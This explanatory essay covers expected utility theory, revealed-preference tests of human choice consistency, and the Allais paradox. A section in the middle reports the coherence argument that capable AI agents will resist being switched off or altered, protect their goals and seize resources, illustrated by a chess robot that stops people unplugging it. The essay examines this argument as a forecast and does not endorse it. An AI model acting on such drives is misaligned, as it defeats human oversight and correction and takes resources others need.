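# Expected utility as a theory of human choice and as an argument about powerful agents

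## What does it mean to say that someone maximises utility?

Expected utility theory is an account of choice when the chooser does not know what will follow from each option. For each option, the chooser scores the possible outcomes, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results, then takes the option with the highest total. Economists have built models of consumers and investors on this rule since the 1940s, and many philosophers treat it as the standard account of rational choice. Since about 2007, some researchers have also used it to forecast how very capable AI systems would behave. These uses share the same mathematics but involve different claims.

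### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The theory starts with a preference relation, which is an agent's ranking of options in pairs. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a shopper, a company or a program. Given two options, the agent may strictly prefer one, be indifferent between them, or have no ranking of them. The preferences need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that somebody can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners and still fit the theory.

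A utility function attaches a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. If the options are a few sure things, say a pear, an apple and a plum, and the agent ranks all of them without going round in a circle, then suitable numbers always exist. Only their order matters, so an agent who prefers the pear to the apple and the apple to the plum can be given utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 1,000, 7 and 0. The encyclopedia compares this to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, where topaz scores 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, not because it is eight times as hard. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal, and for some purposes it is all they need. For example, the usual test of shopping data, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), assumes nothing stronger.

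Once chance comes in, order is not enough. A lottery, in the technical sense, is any option that yields given outcomes with given probabilities. A raffle ticket is one, and so is a job offer from a shaky firm. The expected utility of a lottery A is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o), summing over every outcome o that A might yield.

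The encyclopedia uses an everyday example to show why the numbers now matter. Suppose you are going for a long walk and the chance of rain is 60%. You could end up wet, dry but carrying an umbrella, or dry with your hands free. If you score these outcomes 0, 5 and 10, taking the umbrella is worth 5 for certain and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so you should take it. If you score them 2, 4 and 8 instead, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so you should leave it.

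The second scoring changes the position of the middle outcome relative to the other two. On the first scoring, "dry with umbrella" lies halfway up from the worst outcome to the best, so you would risk a soaking only if the chance of dry weather were better than a half. On the second it lies a third of the way up, so a chance better than a third is enough. The actual chance is 40%, so you would take the risk on the second scoring but not on the first. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore reflect which risks the agent will take.

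A person's preferences fix their utilities except for the zero point and the unit. You can add the same constant to every utility, or multiply every utility by the same positive constant, without changing any choice. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and different-sized degrees, but if today's rise was twice yesterday's in Celsius, it was also twice yesterday's in Fahrenheit.

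In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic argument against using money as the measure of utility. Suppose a ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. It makes sense for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for it, but not for a pauper, although both face the same odds and prizes. The prizes must therefore be worth different amounts to the two men. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick later took utility to be a quantity of pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today use the word only to describe preferences, so that "A has more utility than B for Alice" just means that Alice prefers A to B. A drawback of this definition is that there is no obvious way to compare a utility of 10 for Alice with a utility of 10 for Bob, since no single person's preferences determine both numbers.

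### The four axioms and the theorem

If utility only records an agent's preferences, we need a way to derive the numbers from those preferences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the numbers can be derived from the agent's ranking of lotteries, provided that the ranking meets four conditions, now called the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms.

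Some notation first. A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B. A ≻ B means that she strictly prefers A. The expression pA + (1−p)C stands for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The philosopher Adam Bales sets the axioms out in roughly this form (Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*):

- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Whatever two lotteries you put in front of the agent, she prefers one or is indifferent. She never lacks a ranking.
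- Transitivity: for all A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Being taller than someone works like this too.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, neither of them 0 or 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. However bad C is, some risk of it is small enough to run for the sake of A, and some risk is too big.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C. If you prefer A to B, you still do when a coin toss might hand you C instead of either.

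The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that, for any two lotteries A and B, A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. This is a representation theorem, meaning a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as on a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage and others later extended the approach to cases more like a horse race, where the agent has to supply her own probabilities.

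A small example shows how the numbers come out. Offer a woman called Ruth a choice between $50 for certain and a lottery that pays $100 or nothing. When the chance of the $100 is 50%, she takes the sure $50. At 90% she takes the lottery. Somewhere between, there is a chance at which she finds the two equally good, and suppose that for her it is 70%. Zero and unit are ours to choose, so let U($0) = 0 and U($100) = 1. Since the sure $50 and the lottery are equally good, they must have the same expected utility:

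U($50) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

We can now use that number to predict a choice Ruth has not yet faced. One ticket gives a 50% chance of $50, and another gives a 30% chance of $100; both pay nothing otherwise. The $100 ticket pays more on average, $30 against $25. But the expected utilities are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the $50 ticket and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for the $100 ticket, so Ruth should choose the $50 ticket. If we had set U($0) at 20 and U($100) at 120, U($50) would be 90 and the expected utilities would be 55 and 50, so the prediction would be the same.

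This arithmetic follows from the axioms. Ruth regards $50 as just as good as a 70% chance of $100. The independence axiom means we can replace the $50 in the first ticket with that gamble, so the ticket is worth as much to her as a 50% chance of a 70% chance of $100, which is a 35% chance of $100. She should therefore prefer it to the other ticket, which offers only a 30% chance of $100. If she picks the $100 ticket anyway and sticks to her earlier answer, no utility function fits both choices, so the theory can be tested on people. The 0.7 summarises which gambles she would accept, and doesn't mean that $50 would give her seven-tenths of the pleasure of $100.

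### Four claims under one name

"Expected utility theory" can refer to at least four claims. The descriptive claim is that people choose as if they maximised expected utility, and experiments and market data bear directly on it. The normative claim is that people ought to choose this way, whether or not they do. The mathematical claim is that preferences obeying the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. The predictive claim is that sufficiently capable agents, including artificial ones, will come to fit the theory.

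These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may do little to support another. The Stanford Encyclopedia, for instance, says that the theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations, but that this does not settle how people should decide. Someone who thinks the norm is correct may also expect most people to fall short of it. Nor can an experiment refute the theorem, because the theorem applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms. You can accept the proof and still doubt that any actual person or machine satisfies them.

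The descriptive claim is only that people choose as if they were maximising expected utility, since hardly anyone multiplies utilities by probabilities when choosing a phone contract. Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of theories like this in *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that a theory's assumptions are never realistic, and that the useful question is whether they are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", which we can judge only by the theory's predictions. His example is an expert billiard player (the economics site Evonomics reproduces the passage). We can predict the player's shots by supposing that he calculates angles from formulas very quickly. Nobody believes that he does, but he would not be an expert unless he could somehow reach much the same result.

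Friedman therefore scorned asking businessmen how they make decisions. He compared it to testing a theory of why some people live to a great age by asking eighty-year-olds for their secret. He thought complaints about unrealistic assumptions were largely beside the point unless the critic could also produce a different hypothesis that predicts better over as wide a range. That condition is a real concession, because it leaves "as if" theories with no defence against a rival that does predict better.

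The forecast about AI also comes in an "as if" version. Bales distinguishes a machine that contains an explicit utility function and calculates with it from one that merely behaves as though it did. He works with the weaker claim because he thinks it is enough to predict what the machine will do.

### The coherence argument

Much of the case for expecting future machines to fit a theory from 1940s economics goes back to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was trying to build AI that could improve itself. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture drawn from von Neumann's work.

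In the accompanying talk, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he explained why he was not content to start from axioms. It is hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history will happen to obey some particular list of them. It is more persuasive, he thought, to show that disobeying has a cost. So he recast the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning places where an agent burns up resources with no benefit by its own standards. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, spending time and fuel and never getting anywhere better. (When a trader profits from such a circle, the trades are a money pump.)

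Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, gave the idea its most widely read statement in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of his examples, a hospital administrator named Robert cares only about saving as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. His options include a liver transplant that costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, and a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, no single price per life fits his choices, and he could have saved more people with the same money. If he instead saves as many lives as the budget allows, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if the thought of doing so would horrify him. Several prices may fit his choices equally well, and he need not have any of them in mind.

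Robert's wasteful spending is a dominated strategy, a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. An agent is coherent, in the sense the argument needs, if its preferences have an expected-utility representation. With those two terms the whole coherence argument, as it bears on AI, goes like this:

1. Unless an agent is coherent, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
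2. Sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will be coherent: they will behave as if they maximised expected utility.
4. An agent that behaves in this way will pursue goals. It will steer the world towards the outcomes to which its utility function gives high scores, and will do so across many circumstances.
5. For almost any such goal, it helps to go on existing, to keep the goal unchanged and to have more resources.
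6. So sufficiently capable agents will tend to resist being switched off or altered, and to take resources that others need, unless their designers choose the goals very carefully.

Yudkowsky's essay starts from dominated strategies and ends with expected utility. His "interim answer" is that an advanced machine intelligence would look to us as if it had probabilities and utilities, by default and at least approximately, if we could not see it running around in circles. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on Arbital, the site for which he wrote the essay, summarises the opening premise: if we cannot view an agent's behaviour as fitting some consistent overall ordering of preferences, the agent must be executing dominated strategies. He continued to defend the importance of these results, notably in a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

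The part about danger comes from Omohundro, who used the word "drives" in *The basic AI drives* (2008) for tendencies that will be present in advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. His running example, in the conference talk he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to stop you from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will protect its utility function, because with a different one it would no longer work towards its present goal. It will also try to get more matter and energy, because they allow more chess, and it will do so without any particular concern for who gets hurt. The robot acts on these motives because they help it play chess, even if no programmer put them in.

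Omohundro also gave reasons why capable agents would rid themselves of dominated strategies. Competitors in a market, or rival species, have an incentive to find and exploit an agent's irrationalities, which pushes the agent towards rational behaviour. But this pressure operates only in situations that actually arise. He told his 2007 audience about a male bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a competitor and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Birds had never been under evolutionary pressure to correct this mistake. A self-improving AI, he argued, would look for its own weaknesses, including those that nobody had yet exploited, and remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources.

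Because of that difference, he could concede that "homo economicus" is not a very good model of human behaviour while expecting the classical theory to describe AIs much better. But humans were the main example of general intelligence available when Omohundro and Yudkowsky made the argument, so how well human choices fit the theory is evidence about whether general intelligence comes with coherence.

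## Are people's choices consistent with any utility function?

A person can't be maximising expected utility unless she is maximising something. So before economists look at how people handle risk, they can first check whether any utility function fits a person's choices. A few purchases at different prices can be enough to rule out every reasonable utility function, even though nobody can observe a utility function and strange purchases might just reflect strange tastes.

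### How two shopping trips can refute utility maximisation

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what an observer can infer about a person's ranking from what she chose when other options were available. Suppose that Maya spends $10 a week on apples and bread rolls. In week 1 apples cost $1 and rolls cost $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 rolls. In week 2 apples cost $2 and rolls cost $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 rolls. Each basket would have cost less in the week when she didn't buy it:

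| | 2 apples, 4 rolls | 4 apples, 2 rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in week 1 | $10 (bought) | $8 |
| Cost in week 2 | $8 | $10 (bought) |

In week 1, Maya bought 2 apples and 4 rolls, though she could have bought 4 apples and 2 rolls for $8 and spent the other $2 on more food. If she likes having more food, she must strictly prefer 2 apples and 4 rolls. In week 2, she bought 4 apples and 2 rolls, though 2 apples and 4 rolls would have left her $2 for more food, so she must strictly prefer 4 apples and 2 rolls. A utility function would have to give each basket a higher number than the other, which is impossible.

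Someone who loves rolls might buy the week 1 basket, and someone who loves apples might buy the week 2 basket, but no unchanging taste explains both purchases. This argument assumes that Maya prefers more to less, because someone indifferent between all baskets could buy anything. It also assumes that her tastes stay the same and that the utility function treats a roll in week 1 like a roll in week 2. Otherwise, any behaviour would fit some utility function.

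To extend the idea to many trips, suppose Maya reveals one basket to be at least as good as another if she bought it when the other would have cost no more, and reveals a strict preference if the other would have cost less. These comparisons can form chains, with A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) holds if no chain that returns to its starting basket contains a strict preference. With two goods, every violation shows up in some pair of trips, but with three or more, a violation may involve several trips even though no two of them conflict.

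Anyone who maximises a utility function that always rises with more food will satisfy GARP. In 1967 S. N. Afriat proved, in effect, the converse. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits every purchase on the list. (Concavity means, roughly, that extra food never adds more utility than earlier food did.) This result, Afriat's theorem, makes GARP a complete test of utility maximisation for data of this kind.

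The theorem turns the search for a utility function into a search for a few numbers. Give the basket from each trip i a utility Uᵢ, and give each trip a positive number λᵢ for the value of an extra dollar on that trip. A suitable utility function exists if and only if we can choose these numbers so that, for every pair of trips i and j,

Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of basket i at trip j's prices − amount spent on trip j).

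For Maya this gives U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁. Adding the two inequalities gives 2λ₁ + 2λ₂ ≤ 0, which can't hold when both λs are positive.

Suppose Maya had instead bought 6 apples and 2 rolls in week 1, and 2 apples and 6 rolls in week 2. She still spends $10 each time, but each basket would have cost $14 in the other week, so her purchases no longer conflict. One utility function that fits them scores each basket by its cost at week 1 prices or at week 2 prices, whichever is lower. Both of her baskets score 10. Nothing else she could have afforded scores more, because anything within her budget costs at most $10 at that week's prices. Maya would be choosing exactly as if she maximised this function, although it's hard to imagine anyone having it in mind.

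GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single careless purchase can make someone fail it, so most studies also report how bad the violations are. The usual measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), the fraction to which we must scale down the budgets before all violations disappear. Maya's CCEI is 0.8. If we scale her budgets down to $8, neither basket costs less than the budget, and the violation disappears. Roughly, she could have done as well by her own preferences with 20% less money.

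Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed a different measure. A trader who bought each basket at the prices of the week when it was cheaper, and sold it to Maya at the prices she paid, would make $2 on each basket. That is $4 on her total spending of $20, so her money pump index is 20%. The two measures agree here, but they can differ because the CCEI depends on the weakest link in a cycle, while the money pump index adds up all the links. Echenique and colleagues constructed three purchases with a CCEI of 1 and a money pump index as close to 100% as you like. They stressed that the trader is fictional and serves only to put a dollar value on inconsistency.

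### When passing is easy

Passing a GARP test means little if almost any choices would have passed. Suppose Maya's income doubles while prices hardly change. She can still afford everything she could before, and any combination of goods that uses up her new income would have cost more than her old one. Because her two budget lines never cross, she can't violate GARP however erratically she shops.

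Even when budget lines cross, a short list of purchases offers few chances to detect inconsistency. If Maya had picked a random point on her budget line in each of the two weeks, a third of the points on each line would have cost less than $10 at the other week's prices. She would fail the consistency test only if both picks fell in that third, which happens one time in nine. The other eight times she would pass, and we might call her rational even though she chose at random.

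Economists have long worried that a consumer can pass a test of utility maximisation by chance. In 1962 Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random on their budget lines, and in 1987 Stephen Bronars used such consumers to measure a test's power, the chance that it detects someone who isn't maximising any utility function. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper whose ten purchases pass the test to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. Random choice is only one way of being inconsistent, so they work out how many observations an analyst needs to detect any consumer who departs from utility maximisation by more than a given amount. They assume that small changes in prices lead to limited changes in purchases. The analyst has to know the size of that limit, which is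 difficult in practice, and they present their results as a theoretical foundation more than a ready-made procedure.

More goods make the problem worse, because GARP becomes easier to satisfy by chance. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, proved that, for a fixed number of shopping trips, the share of possible spending patterns that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. The proof assumes that relative prices vary from trip to trip and that this variation neither grows without limit nor shrinks to zero as goods are added. In one of their illustrations with two budgets, 82% of possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and about 95% with three.

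Random choices are less likely to form a cycle when there are more goods. Any cycle must include a step in which goods were more expensive on average on one trip than on another, yet the shopper could still have afforded the other trip's basket. That basket must lean heavily towards the goods that weren't more expensive. A random basket often does when there are only two goods, but with fifty, most ways of dividing up the money spread it thinly over many goods. The basket's cost then stays close to the average, much as the share of heads stays close to half over many coin tosses.

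Crawford and Tian simulated random shoppers to see how fast this happens, using prices as varied as those in a grocery dataset covering 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten trips, over 90% of random spending patterns pass once there are nine goods. Even with 50 trips, the pass rate reaches 95% at 20 goods.

Analysts can make the test stricter by assuming that shoppers rank goods within separate groups, such as dairy or fruit. With 24 goods and ten trips, sorting the goods into six groups of four lowers the pass rate from nearly 100% to 7% or less. But a shopper may fail this stricter test only because the analyst chose the wrong groups. A cleaner test uses very few goods and many budgets that cross, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than in a shop.

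### Experiments with adults and children

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The participants were 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red account by choosing a place on a line. The slope of the line determined how many red points the participant gave up for each extra blue one, and changed at random from round to round. After each choice, the computer picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the participant €0.25 for each point earned in it.

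Here the two "goods" are money if the computer picks blue and money if it picks red. A cautious person splits the points fairly evenly, and a bolder one puts more into whichever account pays more per point. Both can satisfy GARP, as long as each person's choices are consistent with one another.

The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's violations. Only 22.8% of the participants had no violations. Another 22.4% had some but scored above 0.95, which Varian suggested as a cut-off for "close enough". That cut-off is conventional but has no deep justification. The median score was 0.930, but a tenth of the participants scored below about 0.68.

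These figures are more informative than similar figures from shop purchases would be, because the test was hard to pass by luck. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random, and every one of them violated GARP. The simulated participants' average score was 0.659, and only about 5% of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. So most people's choices were far more consistent than random ones, but most still didn't fit any single utility function.

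Participants under 35 scored 0.920 on average, and those 65 or over scored 0.843. The gap by education was smaller, with the most educated averaging 0.899 and the least educated 0.863. Choi and colleagues also compared households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures. In the result that attracted most attention, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who mainly handled the household's finances was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. The estimate changed little when they added controls for past income, risk tolerance and personality.

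Choi and colleagues read this association as evidence of a general decision-making ability that affects life outside the laboratory. They may be right, but their main estimate comes from 517 households and has a wide margin of error, and an association can't show that inconsistent choices made anyone poorer. When they replaced the CCEI with a related index of Varian's, the association was weaker and statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level.

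Children do surprisingly well on an easier version of the test. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry tested 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates. Each participant saw 11 lists of three to seven bundles of potato chip bags and fruit juice boxes, and circled a favourite on each list. They had time to change their choices, and at the end they took home the bundle they had chosen from one of the lists.

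| | Average number of violations (out of 11 choices) | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 26% |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% |
| Random choice | 8.3 | 2% |

The random choosers in the last row picked each bundle as often as the real participants had, which makes them a more realistic comparison than choosers who pick every bundle equally often. Even the 7-year-olds made about half as many violations as these random choosers. Consistency seemed to stop improving at age 11, although Harbaugh and colleagues warned that a more demanding test might still find a difference between the sixth graders and the undergraduates. Children who were better at mathematics were not more consistent.

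### In the supermarket

The experiments are artificial, since nobody divides points between a blue and a red account in daily life. Echenique and colleagues instead studied what people buy with their own money, using two years of checkout records on the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city. Of these households, 396 violated GARP at least once. So having many goods to choose from doesn't keep real households from failing the test, since they don't spend at random like the shoppers in Crawford and Tian's simulations.

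Most of the violations were small. The money pump index was centred on about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly bill of $213. Part of that could come from errors in the recorded prices, because store records mostly contain shelf prices and a shopper with a coupon may have paid less. Echenique and colleagues therefore calculated how large the violations would look if the households were perfectly consistent and the recorded prices contained random errors. The observed violations were small enough to fit that explanation, so they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. But they acknowledge that the test tends to reject too seldom, so this result does not establish that the households were consistent.

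Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared how consistently the same people chose in an experiment and in a supermarket. They used the records of a supermarket chain in southern China to pick out 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables every month for two years. They then persuaded 1,055 of them to do a 22-round version of the two-account task at a nearby store. The average CCEI was almost the same in both settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But the correlation between customers' scores in the two settings was close to zero, both for the CCEI and for three other measures, including the money pump index.

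One explanation is that one task involves risk and the other involves food. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave another 302 customers three tasks on the same kind of screen: dividing money between two risky accounts, dividing it between themselves and a stranger, and dividing a food budget between ham and tomatoes. Scores on these tasks were positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.25 and 0.41. The setting therefore seems to matter more than what the choice is about.

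Chen and colleagues also found that the same customers' supermarket scores were only weakly correlated across different pairs of years, at 0.11 to 0.19. A measure this unstable is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything else, so noise may partly explain the missing link with the experiment. The researchers had to reduce all the meat a customer bought in a month to one quantity and one average price, which could have introduced a lot of noise.

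Some apparent inconsistency may be a change of taste. In the Chinese data, customers' preferences in spring differed from those in autumn and winter, perhaps because many vegetables are at their best in spring. The American households showed no seasonal pattern of this kind. A shopper who wants stew in January and salad in April may violate GARP over the year without making a choice she would regret.

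If general intelligence brought coherence, we would expect more intelligent people to score higher, but the evidence is mixed. More educated people scored somewhat higher in the Dutch panel, but mathematical ability made no difference among the American children. Chen and colleagues gave the supermarket customers they studied seven questions from Raven's matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning. Customers who did better on these didn't have detectably higher CCEIs in the experiment or the supermarket, but they were less likely to choose allocations that were plainly worse than others on offer, a kind of mistake GARP can miss.

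### Do preferences go round in circles?

People's choices can fail a budget test for many reasons. Psychologists have tested transitivity more directly by offering people two options at a time and looking for cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Amos Tversky ran the classic experiment in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He designed five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble offered 25 cents less than the one before it, but the chance of winning was 1/24 higher. Participants saw the chances only as black sectors on a wheel, without numbers. Tversky expected them to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected them to choose the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the fifth, because that difference was too big to overlook. Someone who did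 both would prefer each gamble to the next, but prefer the fifth to the first.

Most of the eight students in the main experiment showed this pattern. Tversky had picked them from a group of 18 because they had shown signs of it in a preliminary session, so the experiment was evidence that such circles could happen, but not that they were common.

People often choose differently when they see the same pair of gambles again, which is why Tversky showed each pair 20 times. He counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), objected that these majorities can form a circle even when no one's preferences do.

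To see why, imagine a man whose mood changes between visits to a café. On a third of his visits he ranks apple pie above brownies and brownies above cake. On another third he ranks brownies above cake and cake above pie, and on the rest he ranks cake above pie and pie above brownies. His ranking is transitive on every visit, but over many visits he picks pie over brownies, brownies over cake, and cake over pie, each two times in three.

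Varying moods can't explain everything, however. Any single transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "pie over brownies", "brownies over cake" and "cake over pie". So if all of a man's choices come from transitive rankings, however often he switches between them, the three proportions can't add up to more than 2:

P(pie over brownies) + P(brownies over cake) + P(cake over pie) ≤ 2.

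The man in the café is exactly at the limit. If he had made each of these choices 80% of the time, the total would be 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce it. Regenwetter and his colleagues used limits like this to reexamine Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of humans and animals. Many of the datasets that researchers had taken as evidence of circular preferences were compatible with transitive preferences that vary.

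This is a good reason to doubt that people commonly have stable circular preferences. But the man in the café still has no single ranking of desserts, and so no single utility function, which is what GARP is meant to detect. The standard is also lenient, because someone who tosses a coin for every choice gets a total of only 1.5 and passes easily without having any preferences.

### What a perfect score means

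If someone passes a demanding GARP test, some stable ranking of the options fits all her choices. Random choosers almost never pass, but a person who does may still have a foolish ranking. For example, a participant in the Dutch experiment who put every point in the blue account in every round would have a CCEI of 1, because she chose as if she cared only about blue points. Yet in a round where she could have had either 50 blue points or 100 red ones, she would have given up an even chance of 100 points for an even chance of 50. Few participants were this extreme, but milder versions of the mistake were common.

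Choi and colleagues measured it by taking each participant's choices and adding a mirror image of them, with the colours swapped. Since the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, a sensible person's original and mirrored choices should still be consistent with each other. The average consistency score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

A perfect score is also little evidence of how a person made her choices. Before using undergraduates, Harbaugh and colleagues tried their chips-and-juice test on graduate students and faculty in economics. Most chose the most extreme bundles, and explained afterwards that they knew this would keep them from violating GARP. They cared more about avoiding embarrassment than about getting the snacks they liked. Their choices would have fitted a utility function for someone who loved chips, although they were trying to look rational.

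Ordinary participants may pass by using simpler rules. Someone who always puts the same number of points in both accounts satisfies GARP perfectly, and someone who weighs up every option but is extremely afraid of risk would make the same choices. Chen and colleagues found that about a quarter of their second group stayed near the middle of the screen whenever the two prices were similar. People who did this in the risk task were more than twice as likely as others to do it in the task about sharing money with a stranger. A preference for the middle of the screen explains this more easily than a link between attitudes to risk and attitudes to strangers. High scores on budget tests are therefore weak evidence about how people or language models make their choices.

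Even a participant who satisfies GARP in all 25 rounds of the Dutch experiment may not be maximising expected utility. GARP allows her to rank the pairs of blue and red amounts in any way, as long as she prefers more to less. To maximise expected utility, she must rank them by half the utility of the blue amount plus half the utility of the red amount.

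## Do people's choices under risk obey expected utility?

Most of what expected utility theory requires beyond GARP comes from the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a person who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it when the same chance of a third outcome is mixed into both. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices designed to challenge this axiom, and experimenters have tested variations on them ever since.

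### The Allais choices

Allais used francs, but experimenters usually set the prizes at $1 million and $5 million. In the first choice, you can have:

- A: $1 million for certain, or
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the second choice, you can have:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing, or
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing.

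Many people choose A and D. It seems reckless to swap a certain million for a gamble that could leave you with nothing. In the second choice you will probably get nothing anyway, and a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance, so you may as well try for the bigger prize.

However sensible this sounds, no utility function fits both choices. For an expected-utility maximiser, choosing A over B means that

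u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Choosing D over C means that

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides gives

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m).

This inequality is the reverse of the first, so both can't be true. The theory allows someone to choose A and C if they have little use for the extra $4 million, or B and D if they have a lot of use for it. It rules out choosing A and D, or B and C, for anyone who isn't exactly indifferent.

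To see how the independence axiom comes in, imagine that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides each prize:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $1m | $0 | $5m |
| C | $0 | $1m | $1m |
| D | $0 | $0 | $5m |

On tickets 1–89, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so by independence those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

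### When the pattern appears and when it reverses

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 articles. Their *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022) reports that the Allais pattern clearly outnumbered the reverse pattern in 38 of these experiments, neither pattern dominated in 27, and the reverse pattern was more common in 16.

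The results of the experiments in Blavatskyy and colleagues' collection depend heavily on the experimental design. The first two rows below come from John Conlisk's 1989 experiments, the next three from a Dutch study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), and the sixth from an experiment Blavatskyy ran in 2013.

| Design | Fits expected utility | Allais pattern (A and D) | Reverse pattern (B and C) |
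|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical millions, odds stated directly | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Hypothetical millions, lottery described in three steps | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Dutch public, hypothetical millions | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Dutch public, small real prizes | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Dutch students, small real prizes | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Small real prizes, evenly split odds | 51.4% | 4.3% | 44.3% |
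| Tossing a coin for each choice | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Someone who tosses a coin for each choice will fit the theory half the time, so a 50% fit doesn't support it. The imbalance between the last two columns is evidence that people violate the theory systematically.

Conlisk tested two versions of the lotteries with the same prizes and the same overall odds, and the Allais pattern almost vanished in the version that broke them into steps. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that, other things being equal, stating the odds directly makes the pattern about 13 percentage points more common. They also found the pattern more often when the middle prize was close to the top one, as in a well-known version with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds.

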